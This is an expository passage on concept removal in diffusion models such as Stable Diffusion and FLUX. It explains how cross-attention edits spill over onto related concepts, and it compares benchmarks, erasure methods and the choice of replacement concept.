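# How Concept Suppression Spreads Through Text Embeddings and Cross-Attention in Diffusion Models

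## How a prompt steers a diffusion model, and what it means to remove a concept

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, and a written prompt steers every step. Developers sometimes want a finished model to stop drawing something, such as a living artist's style or nudity. They could filter the training images and train again, but Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* that this is expensive and its effects can be hard to predict. So developers usually change a small part of the finished model instead, which researchers call concept removal or concept erasure.

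Removing one concept from a model tends to make its images of other concepts worse too. For example, after the English springer, a breed of spaniel, is removed, the model may also draw a worse Clumber spaniel. This side effect is called spillover. It arises from the way a prompt influences the image, which is easiest to see by following one prompt through one model. This section uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, because *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely used model in earlier removal studies.

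### From prompt to image

Given the prompt "a photo of an English springer", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A network called the text encoder then turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, the token's text embedding. Each embedding also reflects some of the token's context, so the embedding of "springer" varies slightly from prompt to prompt. Stable Diffusion's encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match captions with images. According to CompVis' model card, *stable diffusion v1 1*, the developers kept the encoder fixed while they trained the rest of the model.

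A second network, the denoising network, generates the image. It has 860 million parameters, compared with 123 million for the text encoder, according to CompVis. It works on a compressed version of the image, an eighth as wide and an eighth as high, and a decoder expands the result into pixels after the last step. Text enters the network through cross-attention layers, which Ommer Lab's *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* added to the diffusion design so that text and other inputs could guide the image.

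Each cross-attention layer holds two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$. For a token with embedding $c$, the layer computes a key and a value:

$$k = W_k c, \qquad v = W_v c$$

Meanwhile every location in the half-finished image supplies a vector of its own, the query. The layer stacks the queries into a matrix $Q$, the keys into $K$ and the values into $V$, and computes

$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{m}}\right), \qquad O = MV$$

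where $m$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^\top$ scores how well each location matches each token. Softmax turns the scores for one location into weights that add up to one. The output $O$ is then a weighted sum of values for each location, and it passes on into the rest of the denoising network. Put loosely, a token's key settles where in the picture the token has influence, and its value settles what it contributes there.

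Because the weights add up to one, lowering one token's weight raises the others'. Suppose one patch of the image matches three tokens with scores of 2, 0 and 0. Softmax gives them about 79%, 11% and 11% of the weight. If an edit to the first token's key lowers its score to 0, each token gets a third. The other two tokens now have roughly three times as much influence on that patch, even though the edit didn't change them.

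Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, each with its own pair of matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) report in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that these matrices contain 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters, which is about 19 million. Each layer uses the same two matrices for every prompt, so "English springer", "Clumber spaniel" and "church" all go through them, and only their embeddings differ.

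The two matrices also take no input from the image or the step count, so a token in a given prompt has the same key at every step. Orgad and colleagues therefore chose to edit these matrices, which can change how a word is depicted without changing the parts of the model that process the image. But all words share $W_v$, so an edit made for one word applies to the whole vocabulary.

### Joint attention in newer models

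FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, has no separate cross-attention layers. The company published no technical account of it, so Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, reconstructed the design from the source code. FLUX has two text encoders. T5, a language model from Google, supplies one embedding per token, while CLIP supplies a single vector for the whole prompt, which helps to set the scale of the signals inside each block. The token embeddings enter 19 "double-stream" blocks, where text and image have separate query, key and value matrices, but their tokens form one sequence and attend to each other in a single operation. "Single-stream" blocks follow, where text and image also share one set of weights.

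In Stable Diffusion, the image features attend to text embeddings that stay fixed, while in FLUX the image and text attend to each other. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, stress that models like FLUX update the prompt embeddings at every layer. After the first block, the vector for "springer" therefore already contains information about the partly generated image, and its key depends on that image as well as the prompt.

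*EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that methods built for explicit cross-attention layers do not transfer directly to models without them, and that they leave the unwanted concept partly in place. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by editing FLUX's embedding layers, the lookup tables at the start of its text encoders. Models with only single-stream blocks, such as Z-Image, are even harder to edit. *Z-Erase* (2026) argues that suppressing a textual concept in these models must also disturb the image tokens, since text and image tokens pass through the same attention. In its experiments, fine-tuning methods designed for Stable Diffusion or FLUX made image generation collapse completely.

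### What removal means

*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey by Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), defines a concept as any meaningful unit that a model can generate, such as an object (the Eiffel Tower), a painter's style, an abstract notion (freedom) or a sensitive category (violence). Removing a concept differs from machine unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular training examples. A developer who removes the English springer wants the model to stop drawing the breed, even if traces of individual dog photographs remain in its weights. The survey also states an assumption behind most of this work, that concepts are at least partly separate inside the model. Where two concepts are not separate, editing one is likely to affect the other.

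Zhang and colleagues state the two aims of removal formally. Write $\theta_0$ for the original weights, $\theta$ for the edited ones, and $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ for the probability that the edited model produces image $x$ from prompt $c$. The first aim is that for every prompt about the target concept,

$$P_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\left[x \in X_{\text{target}}\right] \le \delta$$

so that unwanted images appear with probability at most $\delta$. The second is that for every prompt in a preserved set,

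$$D\!\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c) \,\|\, p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c)\right) \le \varepsilon$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. Either aim is trivial alone. A model that produces only grey static satisfies the first, and an untouched model satisfies the second.

The second condition covers only the prompts in the preserved set, and nobody can list everything a model can draw. An edit can therefore meet both conditions and still ruin a concept outside that set.

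In the dog example, the English springer is the target concept, the one to remove. The model still has to draw something when a user asks for a springer, so the developer might choose "dog" as the replacement concept. If the developer lists "church" as something that must not change, church is a preserved concept. The Clumber spaniel is a neighbouring concept, close to the target in meaning and appearance, and it is explicitly protected only if someone lists it. Papers use different terms. *Empty SPACE* (2026) calls the replacement a "guide" or "destination", and Zhang and colleagues call it a "proxy". *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025), the source of the springer example, calls it the "target", which is easy to misread because here that word means the concept to remove.

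Many methods pursue both aims by looking for weights that minimize the sum of two errors, as Bui and colleagues describe. The first error is the gap between the edited network's output for "English springer" and the original network's output for "dog". The second is the gap between the two networks' outputs for a prompt whose output should not change.

Developers can make the change in three places:

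- They can edit the text encoder, so that "English springer" comes out of it with a different embedding.
- They can edit the denoising network, often at the key and value matrices, either by training or with a closed-form edit, a weight change that follows directly from a formula.
- They can leave the original weights alone and attach an adapter, a small extra module that changes the model's behaviour. In FLUX, for instance, *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) places adapters in the joint attention of the double-stream blocks and leaves the single-stream blocks frozen.

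### Measuring the damage

No one can compute those two probability conditions exactly, so researchers generate images and score them. The most direct score is classifier accuracy. Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 images for each of ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted how often a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, ranked the correct label first. For the English springer class, accuracy fell from 92.5% before their edit to 0.2% afterwards.

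The same classifier can measure preservation drop, which is the fall, in percentage points, in how often it recognises the non-target concepts. When Zhang and colleagues removed the English springer with Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), an early fine-tuning method, accuracy on the other nine classes fell 20.7 points from 84.9%, a large drop for classes as unrelated as parachutes and petrol pumps. None of the nine is a dog, so even a small average drop on this set wouldn't show whether the model can still draw a Clumber spaniel. An average can also hide a severe drop in one class. Bui and colleagues avoid both problems by testing 25 concepts in five groups of close relatives and reporting the drop for each. They mostly count an image as correct if the right label is among the classifier's top five, which is more forgiving.

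Absolute classifier accuracies from different papers are a poor basis for comparison, because papers can group labels differently. Gandikota and colleagues found that ResNet-50 recognised only 15.6% of the cassette players generated by unedited Stable Diffusion, while Zhang and colleagues, who counted "cassette player" and "tape player" as the same class, report 78.0%. Comparing the change in accuracy within one paper is safer. Accuracy can also miss poor image quality, since a badly drawn spaniel counts as correct as long as the classifier scores "spaniel" above every other class.

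The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt. CLIP converts both into vectors, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) defines the score as the cosine similarity between them; many papers multiply it by 100. Researchers usually compute it on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that most things in COCO have little to do with the removed concept, so the average mainly reflects whether the model still works overall.

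LPIPS compares two images by their features inside a neural network, which matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does. Removal studies use it to compare images generated from the same prompt and starting noise before and after the edit, and a score of 0 means no difference. LPIPS detects changes that the CLIP score misses. After Gandikota and colleagues removed 50 artists, the CLIP score on COCO was 31.22, against 31.32 for the original model, while LPIPS was 0.22. However, LPIPS does not distinguish harm from harmless variation, so a spaniel that now faces left may score worse than one with a slightly wrong coat.

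The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares whole sets of images. It summarises the image features of each set by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_r \Sigma_g}\right)$$

with $r$ for the reference set and $g$ for the generated one. Lower is better. A good deal depends on the reference set. When Gandikota and colleagues removed nudity, a version of ESD that retrains everything outside cross-attention scored 14.16 against real photographs, slightly better than the unedited model's 14.49. Their own edit scored 14.84. Measured against images from the original model, the order flips: 3.73 for ESD and 1.82 for theirs. For spillover the second comparison is the relevant one, because the question is what the edit changed. Even so, one ruined breed of dog barely moves an average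 over thousands of pictures.

The experiment by Orgad and colleagues shows how much these overall scores can miss. They edited key and value matrices to change an assumption rather than remove a concept, for example so that "a dog" would come out green, and then tested neighbouring prompts such as "a cat", which should have kept their usual look. The share of neighbouring images that came out as they should fell from 90.13% before the edits to 68.34% afterwards. The CLIP score went from 31.24 to 30.88, and FID improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10.

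## Which concepts suffer when one is removed

Removing a concept damages closely related concepts most. The most systematic evidence comes from Bui and colleagues, who removed 25 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one at a time and tested all 25 after each removal. Later benchmarks confirm this pattern, but their results differ on how much removal damages everything else.

### Close relatives lose the most

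The 25 concepts form five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has an anchor, such as the English springer, and four related concepts. To find these, Bui and colleagues generated 500 images of the anchor with the unedited model and noted which other labels ResNet-50 ranked among its top ten predictions. Two concepts therefore count as close in this study if a classifier tends to confuse pictures of them. "Clumber spaniel" came up for 315 of the 500 springer images and "Border collie" for 39. Some concepts are much more loosely related to their anchor, such as "projector", which came up for only nine images of cassette players.

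The researchers replaced each removed concept with an empty prompt. After each removal, they generated 500 images of every concept and used the top-five count to measure its preservation drop.

Removing the English springer reduced its share to zero. The shares of the other four dogs also fell sharply, while those of nearly all the concepts in the other groups hardly changed. The remaining removals followed the same pattern.

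Bui and colleagues found strong damage only among related concepts, but they also found weaker damage outside that group when they counted only the classifier's first guess or took its confidence into account. This weaker damage may help explain the large drop that Zhang and colleagues found on nine unrelated classes.

Spillover also depends on direction, since removing concept A can damage concept B much more than removing B damages A. Symmetric similarity measures, such as the angle between two embeddings, cannot fully predict spillover because they give the same value in both directions.

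The bell cote (a small roof structure that holds bells) and the oboe broke the pattern, suffering from almost every removal, including removals of dogs and trucks. The unedited model already drew them poorly, with a share of only about 60%, compared with nearly 100% for most of the others. By the stricter first-guess count, the oboe lost more than 30 points whatever the researchers removed. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the fragile pair was the bell cote and the projector, so fragility seems to depend on how well a particular model has learned a concept. This is probably because a small change to the weights is enough to spoil a poorly learned concept. Such spillover is easy to miss, since few developers would check concepts so unrelated to the one they removed.

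Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, tested more kinds of relative. Their benchmark, EraseBench, contains over 100 concepts and covers four relationships:

- objects that look alike, such as a cat and a tiger
- artists with similar styles, such as Edgar Degas and Mary Cassatt
- members of one category, such as a goldfish and a guppy (the benchmark calls this group "subset-superset")
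- things that people usually mention together, such as the sun and the moon.

They applied five removal methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, again with an empty prompt as the replacement where a method needed one. The methods were ESD; Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the closed-form edit by Gandikota and colleagues; MACE, which combines a closed-form edit with adapters; AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against prompts designed to bring the target back; and Receler, which adds small trained modules after the cross-attention layers. Each concept had more than ten prompts, with ten images per prompt. CLIP classified the images, and the table shows how often it recognised the relatives, in percent.

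| Relationship to the target | Before removal | MACE | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks alike | 85.0 | 66.4 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Similar artist | 69.0 | 49.2 | 27.4 | 22.8 |
| Same category | 92.1 | 66.9 | 60.1 | 36.7 |
| Mentioned together | 88.5 | 70.7 | 64.6 | 57.5 |

UCE harmed other concepts much less. Accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 82.7% on lookalike objects and from 88.5% to 86.1% on paired concepts. But UCE also removed the target less thoroughly. Among the lookalike objects, CLIP still recognised the target in 41.8% of images, compared with 8.1% for Receler.

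Removing a concept affects some related concepts much more than others, which the averages do not show. After "cat" was removed, recognition of the lynx fell from 94% to between 12% and 75%, depending on the method. Recognition of the tiger stayed at 86% or more under four of the five methods, but Receler cut it from 100% to 27%. Recognition of houses and hot-air balloons stayed at 100% under all five methods.

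The results for fish are similarly uneven and give some support to the idea that weak concepts are fragile. Before "goldfish" was removed, CLIP recognised the guppy in only 65% of images and the clownfish in 100%. Afterwards, the guppy dropped to between 15% and 39%, while the clownfish stayed at 95% or higher, except under Receler.

After UCE removes a concept, neighbouring concepts often stay recognisable but lose image quality. Amara and colleagues showed 11 people 50 pairs of images of non-target concepts, with one image in each pair from the original model and one from a model edited with UCE. The participants preferred the originals for overall quality and found fewer distortions in them. They also preferred the originals for how well the image matched its label, but by a smaller margin.

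### How far the damage reaches

If houses and hot-air balloons survive intact, removal might look safe for everything but close relatives. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, found much wider damage. Their benchmark, Side Effect Evaluation (SEE), takes 79 everyday objects from COCO and groups them into 11 categories, such as vehicles, animals and furniture. It then describes each object with up to three attributes:

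- size: small, medium or large
- colour: red, green or blue
- material: wooden, rubber or metallic.

An object can appear with no attribute (1 prompt), one (9), two (27) or all three (27). That makes 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. The researchers generated four images per prompt with each model and checked them with CLIP and with three models that answer questions about images.

Everything outside the target and its variants counts as preserved. If the target is "cup", then "red cup" and "small wooden cup" should disappear, and everything else, from wine glasses to giraffes, should stay. The unedited model passed 92.2% of the preserved prompts when scored with CLIP. It passed 66.9% after removal with UCE, and between 53.3% and 57.6% after removal with five other methods.

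Accuracy was still lower for concepts closer to the removed one, whether Saha and colleagues measured closeness by the cosine similarity of CLIP text embeddings or by the number of attributes that separate two prompts. After the removal of "cup", for instance, accuracy on "wine glass" fell from 91.2% to between 41.5% and 47.4% under the four methods for which they give this result. But most of the preserved prompts are unrelated to the target, so the average loss of 25 to 39 points is too large to come from closely related concepts alone.

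This is hard to reconcile with EraseBench. One difference is that a house is an easy subject to prompt for, while a small blue rubber toaster is an odd one, and the weak-concept finding suggests that difficult subjects have less margin before they fail. The checks also test the whole phrase, so a blue bus presumably fails as a "red bus" even though the model can still draw buses. These differences can't fully explain the conflict, because the unedited model passed 92% of these prompts, a surprisingly high rate for requests as strange as a small blue rubber giraffe. The SEE averages are stronger evidence that removal disturbs detailed prompts than that a model can no longer draw whole objects.

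*Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) compared 11 methods on 18 target concepts and used 1,000 ordinary captions from COCO to check general ability. Removing objects left prompt match and image quality nearly unchanged for almost every method. COCO captions rarely mention the neighbours of a removed concept, so this result is consistent with the damage to those neighbours.

The damage also depends on how many concepts are removed. Removing one dog breed mostly harms similar concepts, but removing dozens of concepts together can also harm unrelated ones. Bui and colleagues also removed all 25 of their target concepts at once and tested 75 others, of which 25 resembled the targets and 50 did not. With ESD, the share of recognisable images fell from 98.8% to 33.4% for five similar instruments (organ, grand piano, guitar, drum and cello) and from 92.0% to 21.6% for five similar electronic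 devices. It also fell for unrelated concepts, from 99.6% to 87.0% for birds, from 100% to 81.6% for fruit and from 96.8% to 64.6% for furniture. UCE left almost nothing recognisable in this test.

### The choice of replacement

How much removing a concept degrades neighbouring concepts also depends on what the model should draw instead. Bui and colleagues took one target from each group and removed it seven times, each time with a different replacement: a synonym, two closely related concepts, a general category, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt.

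Replacing the target with a synonym did the least damage to other concepts but was also the least effective at removing the target. Replacing "garbage truck" with "waste collection vehicle" changes little, because the model draws much the same truck for both phrases. An unrelated replacement removed the target but damaged related concepts about as much as an empty prompt did. The best compromise was a closely related concept, such as a moving van for a garbage truck or a Clumber spaniel for an English springer. This held in all five groups.

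Even replacing "springer" with its general category, "dog", damaged the other breeds. In the vehicle, instrument and equipment groups, a general replacement also removed the target slightly less completely. Strong damage stayed within the target's group whatever the replacement, but every replacement damaged the bell cote and the oboe.

A developer with one target could pick a relative by hand. For longer lists, Bui and colleagues built Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), which searches for a suitable replacement while it trains the model. Let $t$ be a target, $r$ a possible replacement and $C$ the list of candidates. As before, $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the edited ones, and $\epsilon_\theta(t)$ is the noise that the edited network predicts for the prompt $t$. AGE solves

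$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\; \max_{r \in C} \left[ \|\epsilon_{\theta}(t) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(r)\|^2 + \lambda \|\epsilon_{\theta}(r) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(r)\|^2 \right]$$

In the formula's inner step, AGE searches for the replacement that maximizes the bracket. In the outer step, it changes the weights to minimize the same bracket. The bracket is the usual sum of a removal error and a preservation error, with the replacement itself as the concept to preserve, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preservation error. The removal error, on the left, is large when the model's current output for the target is far from the output for the replacement, which rules out synonyms. The preservation error, on the right, is large when the edit has already disturbed the replacement, and the concepts that an edit disturbs most are usually close relatives of the target. AGE repeats the two steps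 throughout training, so the replacement can change as the model does.

The left-hand term alone would favour replacements as far from the target as possible. AGE limits this by considering only the 100 concepts whose text embeddings are closest to the target's. It can also blend a few of these concepts into one replacement, which makes the search continuous, so AGE can follow a gradient instead of trying every word.

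Bui and colleagues compared methods by removing five ImageNet classes at once and testing five others. In the original model, 97.6% of the images of the preserved classes had the right label in the top five. AGE kept this at 95.6%, compared with 79.9% for the best earlier method, 56.1% for ESD and 49.5% for UCE. But the removed classes were still recognisable in 4.3% of AGE's images and in none of UCE's.

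That drawback grew with the number of targets. When AGE removed all 25 concepts at once, using candidates from the ImageNet labels, it preserved the 75 other concepts at 91.8%, but the removed concepts still appeared in about a third of their images. With ESD, they appeared in about a fifth, but preservation was 72.1%. Some of AGE's advantage in preservation therefore comes from weaker removal.

The candidate list also makes a large difference. When ChatGPT wrote the list for each target, the search replaced "church" with near-synonyms such as "chapel" and "shrine". Preservation was high at 96.5%, but the removed classes stayed recognisable in 58% of images. With ImageNet labels as candidates, preservation was 94.4% and only 6.5% of images still showed a removed class. A replacement has to be close enough to the target to preserve neighbouring concepts but still look different from it, and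 the search can only choose from the words on the list.

### Wording, meaning or appearance

Closely related concepts are usually similar in several ways at once. "English springer" and "English setter" share a word, belong to the same category and refer to dogs that look alike. None of these studies was designed to vary one kind of similarity while holding the others fixed, but some of their results come close to that.

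Shared wording clearly plays some part in which concepts suffer. Saha and colleagues show that removing "red car" harms "red bus", and that after "blue couch" is removed, every method they display fails to draw a blue chair. Each pair shares a colour word, but the objects are also related, as vehicles or as seats. Removing "green broccoli" also spoiled "green handbag", which is stronger evidence because a vegetable and a bag have little in common except the colour and its name. But this is a single example, not a measured rate, and in the same benchmark removing "large bed" spoiled "red clock", which shares no words or obvious meaning with it.

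A removal that damages neighbouring concepts can still miss variants of its target, even when they contain the removed word. After the removal of "car", for example, the model can still draw a red car. With every method that Saha and colleagues illustrate, the model still drew a red bird on request after "bird" was removed. The more attributes they added to a target's name, the weaker the removal became. An edit aimed at "car" alone may only partly affect the slightly different embedding that "car" has in "red car".

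EraseBench also shows that sharing the target word doesn't reliably predict which concept suffers more. When Amara and colleagues removed "goat" with UCE, recognition of "Nubian goat" fell from 98% to 70%, while "sheep", which doesn't contain the target word, fell from 99% to 37%. Other methods reversed the order, so which neighbour suffers more depends partly on the method. Receler almost eliminated the Nubian goat, and AdvUnlearn cut it to 33% while leaving sheep at 95%.

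Removing a category's name from a diffusion model usually has surprisingly little effect on the category's members. Saha and colleagues removed each of their 11 category names, such as "vehicle", and then prompted for members, such as "car" or "large pizza". The unedited model produced a recognisable vehicle for 95.7% of vehicle prompts, and the edited models still did so for between 91.6% and 95.4%. In eight of the 11 categories, accuracy stayed around 80% or higher. The effect was larger for kitchen items, which fell from 94.5% to between 58.9% and 66.1%, and for indoor objects such as books and vases, but more than half of the images in these categories still showed a member of the removed category.

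Removing a concept also seems to affect others more loosely associated with it. Locks and keys look quite different, but people mention and photograph them together. When Amara and colleagues removed "lock", recognition of keys fell from 98% to between 30% and 83%. When they removed "sun", recognition of the moon fell from 73% to between 36% and 70%, although the sun and moon also look alike.

Removing the cup harmed the wine glass, which resembles it, more than the saucer, which often appears with it. With UCE, the wine glass lost 44 points and the saucer lost 7. With MACE, the losses were 48 and 13. This comparison is rough because Saha and colleagues tested the wine glass and Amara and colleagues tested the saucer, using different prompts and labels, so the exact gap isn't reliable.

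The best example for appearance is Pikachu, which Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*. They then tested words that CLIP places close to it. Bananas have only their yellow colour in common with Pikachu, but the share of banana prompts that produced a banana fell from 80% to 20% with ESD and to 10% with Receler. Lemons fell from 90% to 30% and 10%. MACE kept about half of the bananas, but the sample images show them in the wrong colour, so the edit may have removed yellow along with the character. Each share comes from only ten images, and the researchers picked these words as illustrations, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single figure.

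Even the banana example doesn't isolate the effect of appearance, because Moon and colleagues chose all their test words by how close CLIP places them to the target. CLIP is trained on captioned images, so two words can end up close together because they occur in similar captions, have similar meanings or describe things that look alike. Closeness in CLIP's text space is the best general predictor of damage in these studies, probably because it combines all three. It still can't explain why the damage between two concepts depends on which one is removed, or why the oboe is damaged whichever concept is removed.

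### Harmful concepts and pictures of people

Much of the interest in concept removal concerns nudity and violence. Few studies directly measure whether removing one kind of harmful content also suppresses another, or how it affects harmless pictures of people.

In addition to their main experiment, Bui and colleagues separately removed "nudity", "gun", "Taylor Swift" and "Van Gogh". All four removals did little damage to the 25 test concepts, apart from the bell cote and the oboe. This is reassuring for unrelated objects such as garbage trucks and trombones, but none of the 25 concepts is a person or a weapon, so the results don't show whether removing "nudity" damages portraits.

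EraseBench contains more relevant pairs. Amara and colleagues removed "gun" and tested "weapon", removed "fight" and tested "boxing", and removed "nudity" and tested the Venus de Milo, an ancient statue of a half-naked woman. They report these results as a single score that combines how fully the target disappears, how well the removal covers paraphrases and how well the neighbour survives. A method can raise that score by removing guns more thoroughly even if it damages other weapons, so the score doesn't measure spillover separately.

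Most other work on several harms targets each one directly. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) compared 13 methods on nudity, violence and horror, but its main score measures each edit only against the theme it was meant to remove. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports success on violence and hate, but only after adding 8,931 training pairs for violent and illegal content, so it provides little evidence about whether an edit for nudity alone would have spread to those categories.

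Removing one harmful concept could plausibly weaken another if the two share features inside a model. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) gives one hint that this might happen. It describes safety-related visual cues that remain recognisable across seven categories of harm, and uses them to extend protection from some categories to sexual content. Most developers would welcome this spillover, unless the shared features also occur in harmless images such as medical photographs or news pictures.

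The evidence of damage to harmless content is stronger. For each of their 33 targets, Moon and colleagues took the 100 dictionary words closest to it in CLIP and generated ten images of each. For the three unsafe targets, the original model drew the requested word in 60.9% of images, compared with 12.4% after ESD and 13.3% after MACE. Both methods caused a larger drop for unsafe targets than for celebrities, artists or fictional characters. With ESD, the drop was 48 points for unsafe targets and 31 for artists. Some of the nearest words to an unsafe concept may themselves be unsafe, so the methods should suppress them, but this seems unlikely to account for most of the loss.

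UCE kept 57.1% of the neighbouring words, but it reduced the share of unsafe images only from 64.7% to 60.3%. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers each image during generation without changing the weights, is a fairer comparison with ESD. It cut unsafe images about as much as ESD did, to 33.9%, and still kept 54.1% of the neighbouring words. That much suppression therefore doesn't require heavy damage to neighbouring words.

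The same problem can occur in newer models such as Z-Image. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) tested the removal of seven categories of harmful content from this model, ranging from hate to illegal activity. A method modelled on ESD achieved a low rate of unsafe images only by severely degrading harmless ones.

The closest measurement for pictures of people comes from Chen and colleagues, who counted two groups of exposed body parts before and after removing nudity. The first group was genitals, breasts and buttocks, and the second was feet, armpits and bellies. They subtracted the percentage reduction in the second group from that in the first, so a precise edit would score high. The best of the 13 methods, a moderate setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, scored only 12 points. One version of ESD scored slightly below zero, and SalUn, which learns from unsafe images, scored −6.4, meaning that both reduced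 the second group more than the parts they were meant to remove. Chen and colleagues suggest that SalUn comes to associate the whole body with nudity.

The choice of replacement may also matter here. When AGE removed nudity, it tried replacements such as "model", "drawing" and "toy", which its developers found closer to feet than to breasts or genitals. The edited model still drew more bare feet than models edited with ESD or UCE, and it showed fewer sensitive body parts.

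These counts are only indirect evidence of harm. A model that now draws a clothed person instead of a naked one will also show fewer bare bellies, which is usually what the developer wants. A much more direct test would be to generate ordinary clothed people before and after the edit and compare how many look right.

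## How the text encoder mixes and overlaps concepts

The text encoder links concepts in two ways before the denoising network runs. It gives different prompts similar embeddings, so an edit aimed at one embedding partly applies to others. It also mixes the words within a prompt, so one word's embedding contains information about other words. The overlap between embeddings helps explain why removing the English springer damages the Clumber spaniel. The mixing of words affects which vectors a developer has to edit to remove the springer.

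### How similar the embeddings are

Researchers usually measure overlap by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In CLIP, even unrelated phrases score well above 0. Goodge, Hooi and Ng (2024), in *When Text and Images Don't Mix*, compared the names of ten everyday classes, such as "airplane" and "cat", with 1,850 labels from ImageNet, most of them unrelated. A class name's average similarity to these labels was typically about 0.75. Images scored only about 0.25 with their correct label, even though CLIP's training rewards a match between an image and its caption.

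The 0.75 figure may not hold for Stable Diffusion. Goodge and colleagues put every label into the same sentence ("This is a photo of a ..."), which probably raised the scores. They also used a different version of CLIP and compared one vector per prompt, whereas Stable Diffusion uses one per token.

A high baseline makes raw similarities easy to misread. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and consists of a part shared by all embeddings and a distinct part at right angles to it. If unrelated prompts have a similarity of 0.75 and their distinct parts have a similarity of 0, the shared part accounts for 0.75 of the squared length and the distinct part for 0.25. Two related prompts with a similarity of 0.85 are then only 0.10 above the unrelated pair, but the similarity of their distinct parts is (0.85 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.4.

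Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *No Concept Escapes the Audit* that text embeddings share a large common component. Because $W_k$ and $W_v$ act on the whole embedding, including this component, an edit can also affect prompts unrelated to the target. They warn that their own closed-form edit would suppress the response to such prompts too, unless it included extra terms to preserve other text.

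Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024) measured the similarity between Stable Diffusion 1.4's word vectors in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*. When a prompt named two animals, the similarity between their vectors averaged 0.454 and ranged from 0.291 to 0.669. Among single words, animals of similar colour or size, such as penguin and panda or turtle and frog, tended to score higher. The researchers attribute this to CLIP's training on images, and the pattern is consistent with the damage to bananas after the removal of Pikachu. Since every pair was two animals, these figures don't show how similar unrelated words are.

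### Why closeness is a rough guide

Distances between CLIP text embeddings sometimes don't match how closely concepts are related. In *CRCE*, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) measured the distance from "dog" to several phrases: 0.419 for "cat", 0.466 for "pig", 0.533 for "service dog" and 0.539 for "guide dog". If the vectors have length 1, as the size of these distances suggests, the cosine similarity to "dog" is about 0.91 for "cat" and 0.85 for "guide dog". An edit that removes "dog" and spreads according to distance would therefore damage "cat" before it removed "guide dog".

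Differences between closely related concepts also account for little of the variation among embeddings. *LiteEmbed* (2026) applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to CLIP embeddings of animals, vehicles and food. The first direction separated broad categories, distinguishing a British Shorthair cat from an SUV, for example. Differences between breeds, such as Maine Coon and Bengal, stood out only along the fourth. Two breeds therefore have similar values along the directions that vary most, and an edit has to act on a minor direction to remove one and spare the other.

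The space is also unevenly filled. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier evidence that common and rare concepts occupy different structures. Because cosine similarity doesn't account for how crowded a region is, the same score can indicate closely related concepts in one region and loosely related ones in another.

Similarity can fail to predict damage. After removing "nudity" from a model, *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) found no correlation between a concept's similarity to "nudity" and the fall in its CLIP score. Apart from "naked", the closest concept was the empty prompt, but its score fell least. The empty prompt may rank so high because it contains little besides the common part. It also describes nothing specific, so its score probably had little room to fall. This result covers only one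 target, and the broader benchmarks did find more damage close to the target, but it shows that a ranking by similarity can put the least damaged concept near the top.

### How the words in a prompt mix

CLIP's text encoder starts with a separate vector for each token, adds a vector for its position, and then passes all of them through several layers of self-attention. Self-attention works like the cross-attention described earlier, except that the queries, keys and values all come from the text. CLIP adds a restriction called a causal mask:

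$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top + M}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so token $i$ receives nothing from the tokens after it. Stable Diffusion always uses 77 positions. It adds a start token and an end-of-text token to the prompt and fills the remaining positions with padding. The prompt "a cat and a dog" looks like this:

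| Position | Token | What its vector can contain |
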